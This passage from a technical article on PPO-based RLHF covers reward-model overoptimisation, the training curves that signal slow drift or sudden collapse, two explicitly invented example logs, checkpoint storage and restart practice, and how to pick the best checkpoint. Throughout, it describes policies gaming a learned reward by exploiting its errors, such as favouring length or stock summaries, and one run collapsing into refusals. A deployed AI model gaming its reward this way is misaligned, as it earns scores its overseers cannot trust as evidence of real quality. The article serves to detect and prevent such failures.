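The measured peak gold score did grow slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, for all three proxy sizes. The pattern held even when random labelling changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Better reward models move the peak, but more comparisons of the same kind move it slowly.

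Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting a fixed set of responses. They left tests with policy training and human preferences to future work. With PPO, the policy can produce text that never appears in samples from the starting model, so the real peak may be lower than these experiments suggest.

New comparisons should help more than additional old ones because they cover the text that the policy now writes. Bai and colleagues collected new human judgements on their latest policies about once a week, and trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged data. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a large benefit. If four rounds each cover a quarter of the distance to d = 20, the gold score in the worked example is 10.3 instead of 2.0, assuming that α and β_g stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era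 of Large Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later analysis by Wolf and colleagues, in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

Some runs may have no peak of this kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among samples. In that work, true quality could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to its scores. An engineer who assumes that quality will rise and then fall might stop a run that was still improving, or keep an early checkpoint from one that had been getting worse since the first step.

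## What the training curves show before and during a failure

A PPO run logs about ten useful numbers every round, none of which measures quality directly. They are more informative together, because slow overoptimisation and sudden collapse change different curves in a different order.

| Logged quantity | Healthy run | Failing run | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Rises, then levels off | Drops suddenly, or keeps rising while judges see no improvement | Collapse, or overoptimisation |
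| Reward after the KL penalty | Rises more slowly than the score | Falls while the score rises, or rises while the score is flat | Drift that costs more than it earns, or a negative KL estimate |
| KL divergence | Grows gradually, then slows | Speeds up, or goes well below zero | Learning rate too high or β too low, or restricted sampling |
| Response length | Changes early, then settles | Keeps growing, or drops suddenly | Reward model that favours length, or collapse into refusals and fragments |
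| Perplexity or entropy | Declines slowly | Falls close to its minimum, or shoots up | Fixed patterns, or incoherent text |
| Policy loss | Fluctuates near zero | Spikes or becomes an invalid number | Oversized update or numerical error |
| Critic loss | Falls, then stays roughly level | Rises severalfold over a few rounds | Critic that cannot predict the reward of new responses |
| Share of clipped tokens | Low and steady | Climbs from round to round | Updates too large for the batch |
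| Gradient norm | Steady or slowly falling | Keeps rising, or stays at the clipping threshold | Growing noise, or learning rate too high |
| Sampling-training mismatch | Small and steady | Rises over many rounds | Numerical disagreement between the two programs, or outdated weights in the sampler |

### Curves that need a second number

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and plotted three reward curves: the average score, the score minus the KL penalty, and the starting model's score on the same prompts. The third curve is useful because a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. A very good answer to one prompt may score 1 and a mediocre answer to another may score 100. If the policy's average rises by 0.3 between two batches and the starting model's average also rises by 0.3, the second batch had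 higher-scoring prompts.

The logged KL divergence depends on response length, because training code usually sums the log-ratios over the whole response. At 0.1 nats per token, a 120-token response contributes 12 nats and a 240-token response contributes 24. The logged value can therefore double without the policy moving further on any token, so it helps to log the per-token value as well.

One reason to distrust fixed limits on total KL divergence is that the same total can be a large or small change per token, depending on the length of the response. Fifteen nats is a large change of 0.375 per token over 40 tokens, but only 0.015 per token over 1,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats anything above 15 nats as an explosion and advises reducing the learning rate to a tenth of its value. Yet Anthropic's 2022 runs, which usually stayed below 100 nats, still produced useful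 models.

The gradient norm, or size of the gradient, is harder to interpret. In the 4-billion-parameter run of Zhang and colleagues, which had no critic, the norm rose as the run approached its collapse. They attribute this to noise, since the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model fits its training data. Kutalev and Markoff saw a flat norm while their model slowly got worse. They normalised the advantages in each batch, which keeps the norm roughly constant even after the score has stopped improving and the gradient consists increasingly of noise. A flat norm in a PPO run with normalised advantages therefore does not show that the model is still improving.

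A gradient norm near zero usually means the policy is not learning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning runs on looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. The successful run trained on school mathematics, and its KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 while its gradient norm stayed near 0.6. In the other run, on harder problems, KL divergence reached only 0.003 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.1.

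Many programs also cap the gradient norm, usually by shrinking the whole gradient, which keeps its direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a lower learning rate when the norm is always at the cap, on the grounds that each step then loses information about the gradient's direction. That reason is wrong for the usual kind of cap. A norm that stays at the cap is still a warning, because any further growth is hidden, and it is better to log the norm before it is capped.

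The critic's loss is measured in squared units of reward. If rewards become twice as spread out and the critic predicts just as well in relative terms, the loss quadruples. Dividing the loss by the variance of the critic's targets removes this effect.

Clipped tokens are most informative at the first gradient step of a round. If the trainer has recomputed the old probabilities, any clipping at that step means two calculations of the same probability disagree.

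### A slow failure and a sudden one

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on monitoring PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and plotted the reward alongside the model's win rate against the supervised model it started from. Loss and reward looked healthy throughout training, but human raters and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement.

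A comparison of the training curves of good and bad policies showed that KL divergence and response length rose in the failing run, while perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the policy gives its own tokens. If the policy typically gives them a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.8 it is 1.25. Low perplexity together with long responses indicated that the policy had settled on a few patterns and was repeating them with high probability.

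The scores also developed a long tail, with some responses scoring far above the rest. The mean cannot show this, because a batch in which every response scores 2.0 has the same mean as one in which 90% score 1.5 and 10% score 6.5. In the second batch, the top 10% are the responses to check for exploited errors in the reward model.

Zheng and colleagues chose these measures after they knew which policies were bad, and they did not count how often the same changes occur in healthy runs. They also found it difficult to tell apart two policies of similar quality, and they recommend the measures for detecting serious deviations. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with rewards computed by a program, also mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

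The PPO failures that Lin and colleagues saw with a 3-billion-parameter model looked quite different. The policy suddenly began refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. They list three signs: a shorter average response, broken-off sentences in randomly displayed samples, and a sudden drop in reward. They found a fourth sign, a rise in the critic's loss before or during the collapse, only when they went back through the training records.

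### Why length can move either way

In a slow failure, responses usually get longer because the reward model scores longer ones higher. The text stays fluent, and each update makes it a little longer.

Length can fall much faster, because a response ends as soon as the policy samples the end token. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.005 at every position, responses average 200 tokens. If the probability rises to 0.02, they average 50. An update that damages the policy can easily cause an increase of that size.

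The KL penalty in PPO's reward may then favour short responses. Suppose the policy has drifted so far that each token adds 0.4 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.05, a 200-token answer with a score of 2.0 has a penalty of 4.0 and a total reward of −2.0. A 20-token fragment with a score of 0 has a penalty of 0.4 and a total reward of −0.4, so the update favours the fragment. A critic that undervalues early positions can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the refusals may have a simpler cause, since half of their task was harmlessness and refusing is an easy way to be harmless.

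The policy can also stop producing the end token, so that responses run on until they reach the length limit. The average length may hide this at first. If 10% of responses reach a limit of 1,000 tokens and the rest stay at 150, the average is only 235. The share of responses that reach the limit shows the problem sooner.

### When the KL estimate falls below zero

True KL divergence is never negative, but the estimate PPO logs is right on average only if the tokens come from the policy's full distribution. *StackLLaMA*, Hugging Face's 2023 guide to training a LLaMA model with PPO to answer programming questions, warns that some ways of generating text break this condition. For example, a minimum length forbids the end token, and batch generation pads finished responses with extra tokens.

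Suppose the policy has finished its answer and gives the end token a probability of 0.98, but the minimum length rules that token out. The sampler then picks another token, which has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.05 under the reference model. The log-ratio for this token is ln(0.001/0.05) ≈ −3.9, so ten such tokens add about −39 nats to the KL estimate.

PPO subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward, so a negative estimate becomes a bonus. At β = 0.05, an estimate of −40 nats adds 2.0 to the reward, as much as a good answer might earn from the reward model. Earlier tokens get credit for this bonus through the advantages, so the policy can learn to finish as early as possible and let the sampler fill the rest with forced tokens. In the log, the reward after the penalty rises above the reward model's score, which is impossible with a correct estimate.

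Small negative KL estimates are harmless. When the true divergence is 0.001 nats, the average over 512 responses varies by about 0.002 from sampling alone and falls below zero in roughly three batches out of ten. Sampling noise cannot explain a value of −5 or −40. The guide recommends starting with plain sampling and adding restrictions only later.

Some programs log a different estimate, r − 1 − ln r, which cannot be negative. Here r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The forced token above has r = 50 and would give +45 nats, so the same fault looks like an explosion of the KL divergence.

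### Two invented logs

The numbers in both logs are invented. Both logs use a β of 0.05, and each reading averages 512 responses, so sampling alone makes the score vary by about 0.09. The first log shows a sudden collapse. Its last column gives the number of responses that break off mid-sentence, counted by a person who read 20 at random.

| Round | Score | KL (nats) | Reward after penalty | Length | Critic loss | Clipped tokens | Broken off, of 20 |
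|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.80 | 12.0 | 1.20 | 180 | 0.20 | 2% | 0 |
| 310 | 1.86 | 12.4 | 1.24 | 182 | 0.21 | 2% | 0 |
| 320 | 1.84 | 13.0 | 1.19 | 178 | 0.34 | 3% | 1 |
| 325 (stop) | 1.78 | 14.6 | 1.05 | 171 | 0.65 | 6% | 5 |
| 330 | 1.50 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 118 | 1.40 | 13% | 12 |
| 335 | 0.10 | 34.0 | −1.60 | 40 | 3.10 | 21% | 19 |

At round 320 the critic's loss is up by more than half and one response breaks off, but neither is enough to act on. A few unusual prompts can raise the loss for one round, and if 2% of responses break off throughout training, a sample of 20 contains at least one such response about a third of the time.

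Round 325 is the first point at which stopping is justified. The critic's loss has tripled and has risen in two readings in a row, three times as many tokens hit the clipping limit as at the start, and five of 20 responses break off, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 2%. The score of 1.78 is still within the noise. Five rounds later, it has fallen by more than three times the noise and the failure is obvious. If the critic's loss had tripled at round 325 but all the responses had been sound, it would have been better to wait a few more rounds.

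The second log shows a slow drift. Every 200 rounds, a judge compares 400 of the policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Round | Score | KL (nats) | Reward after penalty | Length | Perplexity | Win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 170 | 2.2 | 60% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 20 | 1.30 | 190 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 600 | 3.0 | 30 | 1.50 | 225 | 1.8 | 63% |
| 800 (stop) | 3.7 | 42 | 1.60 | 270 | 1.5 | 57% |
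| 1,000 | 4.4 | 55 | 1.65 | 320 | 1.3 | 46% |

Both reward curves rise throughout, so neither gives a reason to stop. Up to round 400, the other columns are consistent with a model that is learning to give fuller answers, as are the judge's verdicts. By round 600, the score has risen another 0.7, but the win rate has gone from 64% to 63%. That change is too small to be meaningful, because with 400 comparisons the win rate varies by about 2.5 points from sampling alone. Round 600 is a good time to read the highest-scoring responses and judge more prompts.

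At round 800 the win rate is seven points below its best value, about twice the noise in the difference between two readings. That drop alone would be weak evidence of a failure, but answers are also 42% longer than at round 400 and perplexity has fallen from 2.0 to 1.5, which is the pattern Zheng and colleagues found. Together, these changes justify stopping the run at round 800. By round 1,000 there is no doubt about the failure, but the model is worse than it was at the start.

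The log would be inconclusive without its last column. Judging hundreds of answers costs money, and Kutalev and Markoff instead used standard benchmarks, including GSM8K and tests of programming and general knowledge, and stopped training if any score began to fall. This catches a loss of general ability but not an answer style that people dislike. Their final model had lost little or nothing on the benchmarks, yet in side-by-side comparisons it was worse than the starting model on some types of task.

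### False alarms

If noise pushes each of ten curves past its alarm limit in 1% of rounds, a run of a thousand rounds gives about 100 false alarms. Requiring the same curve to cross its limit in three successive rounds reduces the expected number to about 0.01, if the noise in each round is independent. This delays each alarm by two rounds, which matters little in a slow drift but could matter in a collapse that takes ten rounds.

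Temporary spikes are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026), which modifies GRPO, reports occasional sharp spikes in KL divergence and gradient norm in runs that earned more reward than ordinary GRPO. It attributes the gradient spikes to the method's continued learning from groups with identical scores, which give GRPO no gradient. The KL divergence did not keep growing after its spikes. These runs did not collapse, although their higher reward does not prove that their answers were better.

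An early change in length is weak evidence that a run is failing. All the PPO variants that Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones, showed similar shifts in length and perplexity at the start of training. In Kutalev and Markoff's run, length and score rose together at first, but the score later kept rising for other reasons.

The level of entropy is especially hard to interpret. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with GRPO. In one version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled, although nothing crashed and the reward could still look acceptable. In a later version, entropy fell from about 0.73 towards 0.64 while accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points. The absolute drops are similar (0.12 and 0.09), but the first is 63% of the starting value and the second is 12%. A limit on the relative drop would not always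 work either, since some of Verma's other runs improved at low entropy. These results come from one person's logs, mostly of single runs.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more dramatic case, in which an 8-billion-parameter agent had no successful attempts in three consecutive evaluations between steps 20 and 30. The run recovered without help and ended with 85% success. Another run with the same recipe and a different seed also fell to zero at about that time, but stayed there for 27 evaluations. At step 30, nobody could have told the two runs apart by their success rates.

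Reading samples is the best check on an alarm, because a spike in KL divergence calls for different action depending on whether the text is sound or broken. A random sample of 20 responses has an 88% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 10% of responses, but only a 33% chance if the fault affects 2%. It therefore helps to also read the highest-scoring, longest and shortest responses in the batch, where exploited reward-model errors and broken endings are often more common. Using the same prompts each time also makes gradual changes in style easier to see.

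### How early can a signal predict collapse?

Wang tested a warning rule on runs not used to design it. The agents were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly carrying out household tasks in a text-based game. They trained with GRPO and got an extra reward for predicting their next observation. Training failed in every run that kept this reward with GRPO's standard normalisation. In the household game, the agents in these runs ended up in situations where nothing changed, and they predicted perfectly but completed no tasks.

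The rule gives a warning when three conditions hold at once: entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and attempts last at least 95% of the permitted number of steps. Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs and then kept them fixed. The rule detected three further collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and gave at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Entropy alone would have done worse, since in one healthy run it fell to 0.04 shortly before success rose from 28% to 59%.

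These samples are small. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and one false alarm in eleven with a true false-alarm rate as high as 36% (one-sided 95% confidence limits). Two of the rule's three conditions are also specific to this kind of failure. The rule would probably have missed a different collapse in the same study, in which the agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36 and its attempts did not run to the limit. A PPO run with a learned reward model would need its own conditions, based for example on the critic's loss and the share of truncated responses, and these would need the same testing on new runs.

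In Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, response length surged about 190 steps before the collapse. They use this surge to time their learning-rate schedule. The sampling-training mismatch rose too late to serve as a warning. But runs with the schedule had the same surge and stayed stable, so the surge does not show that a run will fail. Zhang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and length can triple in a healthy run when a model learns to reason at greater length.

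## Saving checkpoints and restarting from them

A checkpoint can consist of the policy's weights alone, which are enough to evaluate or release the model. Resuming training as if it had never stopped also requires everything else that affects the next update. In PPO, a checkpoint with all of this can take fourteen times as much disk space as the policy's weights alone.

### What a resumable checkpoint contains

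OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, can save checkpoints and restart training from them. According to its documentation page *Checkpointing*, a checkpoint contains the model weights, the state of the optimiser and learning-rate scheduler, and the position in the dataset. It can also include a second copy of the model in the standard Hugging Face format. One setting keeps only that second copy, which saves space but makes it impossible to resume training. Saving the critic is a separate option for PPO.

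The full state of a PPO run is longer than that list:

| Part of the state | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Policy weights | There is nothing to resume |
| Critic weights | A new critic gives poor advantages until it has learned to predict the reward |
| Running averages of both optimisers | The first updates are several times too large |
| Learning-rate schedules and step counter | The learning rate jumps back to its starting value |
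| Position in the prompts | The policy sees some prompts again and may never reach others |
| State of the random number generators | Nobody can replay the run to find out what went wrong |
| Running reward statistics | The scale of the rewards may change |

One copy each of the frozen reference and reward models is enough.

The optimiser's averages matter because Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, averaging shrinks them, and a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. If the averages restart from zero, Adam's correction for this makes the first step equal to the full learning rate for every weight, more than four times that typical step. Raising the learning rate gradually after the restart avoids such a large first step. The K2 Team, which trained the six open models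 in *K2-Horizon* (2026), restarted pre-training of its largest model from the weights alone and raised the rate over 1,000 steps.

If the scheduler is not restored, a restart late in Zhang and colleagues' schedule would return to the full learning rate at which their original run had collapsed, which could undo the fix.

Missing reward statistics are harder to notice. Suppose the program has been dividing scores by a running standard deviation of 2. If it restarts from a default of 1 and adjusts slowly, the scores suddenly double, the critic's predictions are on the wrong scale, and a KL coefficient of 0.05 has the effect that 0.025 had before. OpenRLHF's list of what a save contains includes neither reward statistics nor random states, so anyone who normalises rewards this way should check how the program restores the statistics.

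A checkpoint should also be saved with the training settings in use at the time. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that manage reinforcement-learning runs. An agent can change the KL settings or the loss during training, and each new settings file has to repeat any earlier changes that should stay in effect. The system also records which run and checkpoint each resumed run came from, because step numbers repeat after a rollback and two different models may both be called "step 330".

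Even when a checkpoint saves the complete training state, a run resumed from it rarely matches an uninterrupted run bit for bit. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes six trajectories that resumed with their optimiser and random states restored, and does not claim that any of them exactly matches an uninterrupted run.

### Storage for a 7-billion-parameter model

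The weights of a 7-billion-parameter policy take 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Mixed-precision training commonly keeps a 16-bit copy of each weight for computation, a 32-bit master copy, and two 32-bit running averages for Adam. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 98 GB for the policy. A critic of the same size doubles this to 196 GB. The rest of the training state is negligible by comparison.

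A run of 1,000 rounds doesn't need a full save at every point of interest. Old checkpoints mainly serve as candidates for the final model, so their weights are enough. Full saves are for recovering from a recent failure. A mixed schedule could look like this:

| Schedule | Saves kept | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights every 50 rounds | 20 | 14 GB | 280 GB |
| Full state every 10 rounds, latest three only | 3 | 196 GB | 588 GB |
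| Both of the above | 23 | – | 868 GB |
| Full state every 50 rounds, all kept | 20 | 196 GB | 3,920 GB |

The number of full saves to keep depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the program saves every k rounds and keeps the latest n saves, the oldest is at least (n − 1) × k rounds old. Three saves made 10 rounds apart therefore reach back at least 20 rounds. If a failure goes unnoticed for longer, all three may be damaged, but an engineer can still restart from older policy weights with a new critic and optimiser.

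*K2-Horizon* describes a similar arrangement for pre-training. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, but usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

Automatic deletion can discard the best checkpoint of an RLHF run. OpenRLHF can cap the number of checkpoints it keeps, and it deletes the oldest first, but in an overoptimised run the best model is one of the older ones. With saves every 50 rounds and a cap of three, only the checkpoints from rounds 700, 750 and 800 would remain at round 800. If the model had peaked at round 400, that checkpoint would have been deleted.

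LoRA removes most of the storage problem. If a model has 32 layers with four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each, rank-16 corrections to all of them have about 16.8 million trainable numbers and take 34 MB at 2 bytes each. *LLMZero* (2026), a system that searches for training strategies by branching from earlier checkpoints, saves only these corrections to save space. As a result, every branch must keep the same rank.

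### How often to save

The gold-score curve of Gao and colleagues shows how close a checkpoint has to be to the best point of a slowly overoptimising run. The slope is zero at the peak d*, so a small miss costs very little. The curve's second derivative there is −β_g/d*, and the peak score is β_g d*. The share of the peak score lost by missing d* by x is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\beta_g x^2/(2d^*)}{\beta_g d^*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{d^*}\right)^2$$

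With α = 1 and β_g = 0.3, the score peaks at d* ≈ 10.3. A checkpoint whose d is 2 away from the peak scores about 2% below the best, and halving that distance cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

If saves are h apart, the nearest one is at most h/2 from the peak, and the loss is at most (h/d*)²/8. The loss is therefore at most 2% if h is no larger than 0.4 d*. In a run where d grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the peak comes at round 500, saving every 200 rounds would be enough. But the peak's position is unknown in advance, and an earlier peak needs closer spacing. Saving every 50 rounds keeps the loss below 2% for any peak after round 125.

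Saving a checkpoint every fixed number of rounds is convenient, but it doesn't always space the checkpoints well. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, evenly spaced rounds were also roughly evenly spaced in d, the distance from the reference model. With a penalty, the drift slows and may stop, so many of the later checkpoints are about equally far from the reference model. With a higher learning rate, the model reaches each distance in an earlier round. The program can instead save whenever d has grown by 50% since the last save. With saves at d = 4, 6, 9, 13.5 and 20 (KL divergences of 16, 36, 81, 182 and 400 nats), the best checkpoint would score within about 2% of the peak if the peak fell anywhere in that range.

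Saving by KL divergence also makes runs easier to compare. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that a higher KL penalty can mean more training steps before the policy reaches a given divergence. He adds that the penalty reduces overoptimisation at that divergence, but Gao and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their runs. Testing whether the penalty helps in a new project requires checkpoints at matching divergences, not matching rounds.

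Saving checkpoints at fixed intervals as well is safer than relying on KL divergence alone to trigger saves. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A faulty KL estimate that stays below zero would never trigger a save.

Checkpoint spacing matters more when a run collapses suddenly. The model may be at its best a few rounds before the collapse and useless a few rounds after it, so the quality lost by using a checkpoint away from the peak does not shrink with the square of its distance from the peak. If full checkpoints are saved every k rounds, a restart discards the damaged rounds and repeats about k/2 rounds of sound training on average. If a run collapses every 10 to 20 rounds, saving every 50 may leave no usable checkpoint between one collapse and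 the next.

Hardware failures are another reason for frequent full saves. Suppose each save pauses training for c minutes and the hardware fails every M minutes on average. If the program saves every T minutes, pauses take up a fraction c/T of the time and repeated work takes up about T/(2M). The total is smallest at T = √(2cM). For a two-minute pause and one failure a day, that is 76 minutes. If writing the checkpoint in the background shortens the pause to half a minute, the best interval falls to 38 minutes. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, WeChat-YATT, that saves in the background so that it can save more often.

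### Lin and colleagues' restart

Lin and colleagues ran PPO on their 3-billion-parameter model and saved a checkpoint after every round. When the model collapsed, they went back to the checkpoint from three rounds earlier and replaced the critic with a newly initialised one. They trained only the critic for one round, then resumed normal training.

The final reward was much higher with the restart than without it, but training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 rounds, or about 5,000 to 10,000 responses at 512 per round.

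It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the new critic, because Lin and colleagues do not report a restart with the old one and do not quantify the improvement.

A single round may have been too little for the new critic. The developers of InternLM2, an open language model, froze the policy for 50 rounds while they trained the critic (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024). Their critic started as a copy of the reward model without its scoring layer. Its loss was higher than a critic copied from the supervised model had during the first few rounds of PPO, and was consistently lower only after about 20 rounds. Yuan and colleagues argue that the critic's fit to the policy matters more when the policy is already good at its task, and a policy in mid-run is usually better than the one PPO started with.

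Going back three rounds may also not have been enough. In the invented log of a collapse, stopping was justified at round 325, but the critic's loss was already rising three rounds earlier, at round 322. The last reading without warning signs was at round 310, so the full save from that round would be a safer starting point.

### Restarts in pre-training

Lin and colleagues took the idea from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the PaLM engineers saw about 20 spikes in the loss during pre-training. They returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

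Skipping data has no close counterpart in PPO. A pre-training batch is fixed text, so it can be skipped. In PPO the policy generates the responses, and a restart with a different random seed produces new ones even for the same prompts. If a bad critic caused the failure, skipping prompts will not fix the problem.

Skipping batches doesn't always work in pre-training either. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a test in which every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent values was skipped and the optimiser was returned to an earlier state. The spikes came back later, which suggests that the weights and optimiser state had become unstable regardless of the batch. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports better results for the Ling models, whose developers skipped the update, returned its data to later batches at random, and lowered the learning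 rate if the spike persisted.

*K2-Horizon* describes failed restarts in unusual detail. In the first pre-training phase of the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The K2 Team resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss spiked within the next four steps. Training got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000. The loss then spiked again later in the run, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before getting past the spikes by going back to step 200,000.

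A complete save should produce this kind of repetition. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) proves that a run resumed with its full state follows the same path as an uninterrupted one, apart from randomness in the order of the data. This is ideal after a power cut, but a run restarted this way from a point where a collapse is already under way will probably fail again. Rolling back further may help because small numerical differences have more time to change the path, though the K2 Team's account does not establish the reason.

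### What else has to change

PPO has more randomness than pre-training because the responses are sampled, and engineers can vary this randomness to investigate a collapse. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study mostly of GRPO, restored the complete state from the middle of a run and then deliberately changed the randomness of later rollouts. After a collapse, engineers can use the same technique to resume four copies from one checkpoint with different seeds. If all four collapse at about the same round, the saved state or the settings are probably the cause. If only one collapses, the original failure may have been bad luck, and a new seed might be enough to avoid it.

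When the settings cause the instability, the learning rate is often the first thing to change. Verma describes runs with program-computed rewards that were stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapsed. The learning rate was constant, and entropy was falling. He fixed this by lowering the rate gradually over the run. Restarting such a run from step 70 at the same constant rate would not remove the cause.

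The optimiser's saved state sometimes contributes to instability. *LLMZero* resumes from weights alone, partly to avoid inheriting unhelpful momentum and partly so that the next phase can use a different batch size or optimiser. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cleared the optimiser state and also replaced the reference model when the score on programming problems dropped sharply, or when KL divergence jumped while progress had stalled. This restored stability and allowed more training.

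Replacing the reference model is risky if the new one is degraded, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a degraded model. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports this effect in repeated rounds of self-training with REINFORCE, where a KL penalty tied to degraded references made recovery harder. The new reference should therefore be a checkpoint that has passed an evaluation, rather than simply the latest one.

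In that study, training that continued from the best checkpoint, at step 50, ended with 81% of problems solved at the first attempt. Training from the collapsed checkpoint, at step 150, ended at 0% and did not recover within 20 steps. But the benefit of starting from a good checkpoint did not last over many rounds of self-training, which fits the repeated collapse that Lin and colleagues experienced.

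Changing the reward can reverse milder damage. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) first trained models on rewards based on their own confidence, which reduced the variety of their answers. It then resumed training from the checkpoints at steps 50 and 105, using GRPO with rewards for correct code. In two of three cases, the later checkpoint reached nearly the same accuracy as the earlier one (14.2% against 14.6%, and 14.8% against 15.1%). In the third case, where variety had fallen furthest, accuracy briefly reached 13.9% and then declined to 12.9%.

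In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), training uses one additional reward at a time. When the program retires a reward, it restores the weights, optimiser, scheduler and step counter from the highest-scoring checkpoint of that phase, then switches to the next reward. In RLHF, the corresponding step after overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If the reward model stays the same, a run restarted from before the peak in quality will usually reach that peak and decline again, so stopping and keeping the best checkpoint saves compute.

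A training program can undo some failures before saving them to disk. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used PPO to control simulated pedestrians, kept a copy of the policy from before each gradient step. If the step moved the policy too far from the one that had sampled the batch, the program restored the copy and collected new data. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the extra copy would take another 14 GB of memory. This method guards against a single oversized step but would not catch a bad critic that pushes the policy in the wrong direction over many small steps.

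Automatic restarts also need a limit. The K2 Team deliberately let its monitor return to the same checkpoint indefinitely, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention. If a PPO run restarts with a new critic and a lower learning rate and collapses again at about the same point, that is a good reason to stop training and evaluate the checkpoints already on disk.

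## Choosing among the saved checkpoints

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and evaluated the saved checkpoints every 200 steps on validation prompts. They kept the checkpoint with the highest reward to guard against overoptimisation.

Validation prompts show whether the policy has learned something that works only on its training prompts, which can happen when a run passes over a small set many times. They can miss overoptimisation. Suppose the reward model gives an extra point to any answer that ends with a bulleted summary, and the policy learns to add one to 80% of its answers. It will do the same on new prompts, so the validation reward rises by 0.8 points along with the training reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score that PPO optimised kept rising after true quality had peaked, so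 choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward would have picked the last one. This rule protects against collapse and memorised prompts, but not against overoptimisation, the failure that worried Huo and colleagues.

Reward on new prompts can still be a good guide while the policy remains close to its starting point. Huo and colleagues compared standard PPO with five versions that discarded responses whose scores looked unreliable, each with a different threshold. The evaluation reward ranged from 2.10 to 2.56, and the win rate against the starting model from 57.4% to 63.5%. The six models ranked in the same order on both measures, except that the top two swapped places. The model with the highest reward had a win rate of 62.9% and the one with the second-highest had 63.5%, a gap that sampling noise could easily explain. These were finished models trained with different settings,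 so they provide only indirect evidence about checkpoints from a single run.

A reward model is also more reliable for comparing models that were not trained against it. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI chose its supervised model by the reward model's score on a validation set. The supervised model had not been trained against that reward model, so it could not have learned to exploit its errors.

### What each signal costs and misses

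| Signal | Extra cost per checkpoint | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | None, because the log already contains it | Memorised prompts and errors in the reward model |
| Reward on held-out prompts | A few hundred responses and their scores | Errors in the reward model |
| Separate reward model | The same, plus training a second reward model once | Errors that both reward models share |
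| AI judge's win rate | The same responses, plus one or two judge calls for each | The judge's biases, such as a preference for length |
| Human comparison | Hundreds of paid judgements | Rare faults, and errors that raters cannot spot |
| Capability benchmarks | Hundreds or thousands of answers that a program can mark | Flattery, needless refusals and poor style |
| Fixed KL budget | None | Where quality peaks with this particular reward model |

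Different signals can lead to very different choices of checkpoint from the same run. In the invented log of a slow drift, the reward model's score and the reward after the KL penalty were both highest at round 1,000, when the model won only 46% of comparisons with its starting point. Under a KL budget of 50 nats, the choice would have been round 800, which had a win rate of 57%. The judge's win rate was highest at round 400, at 64%, but round 600 was too close to distinguish from it.

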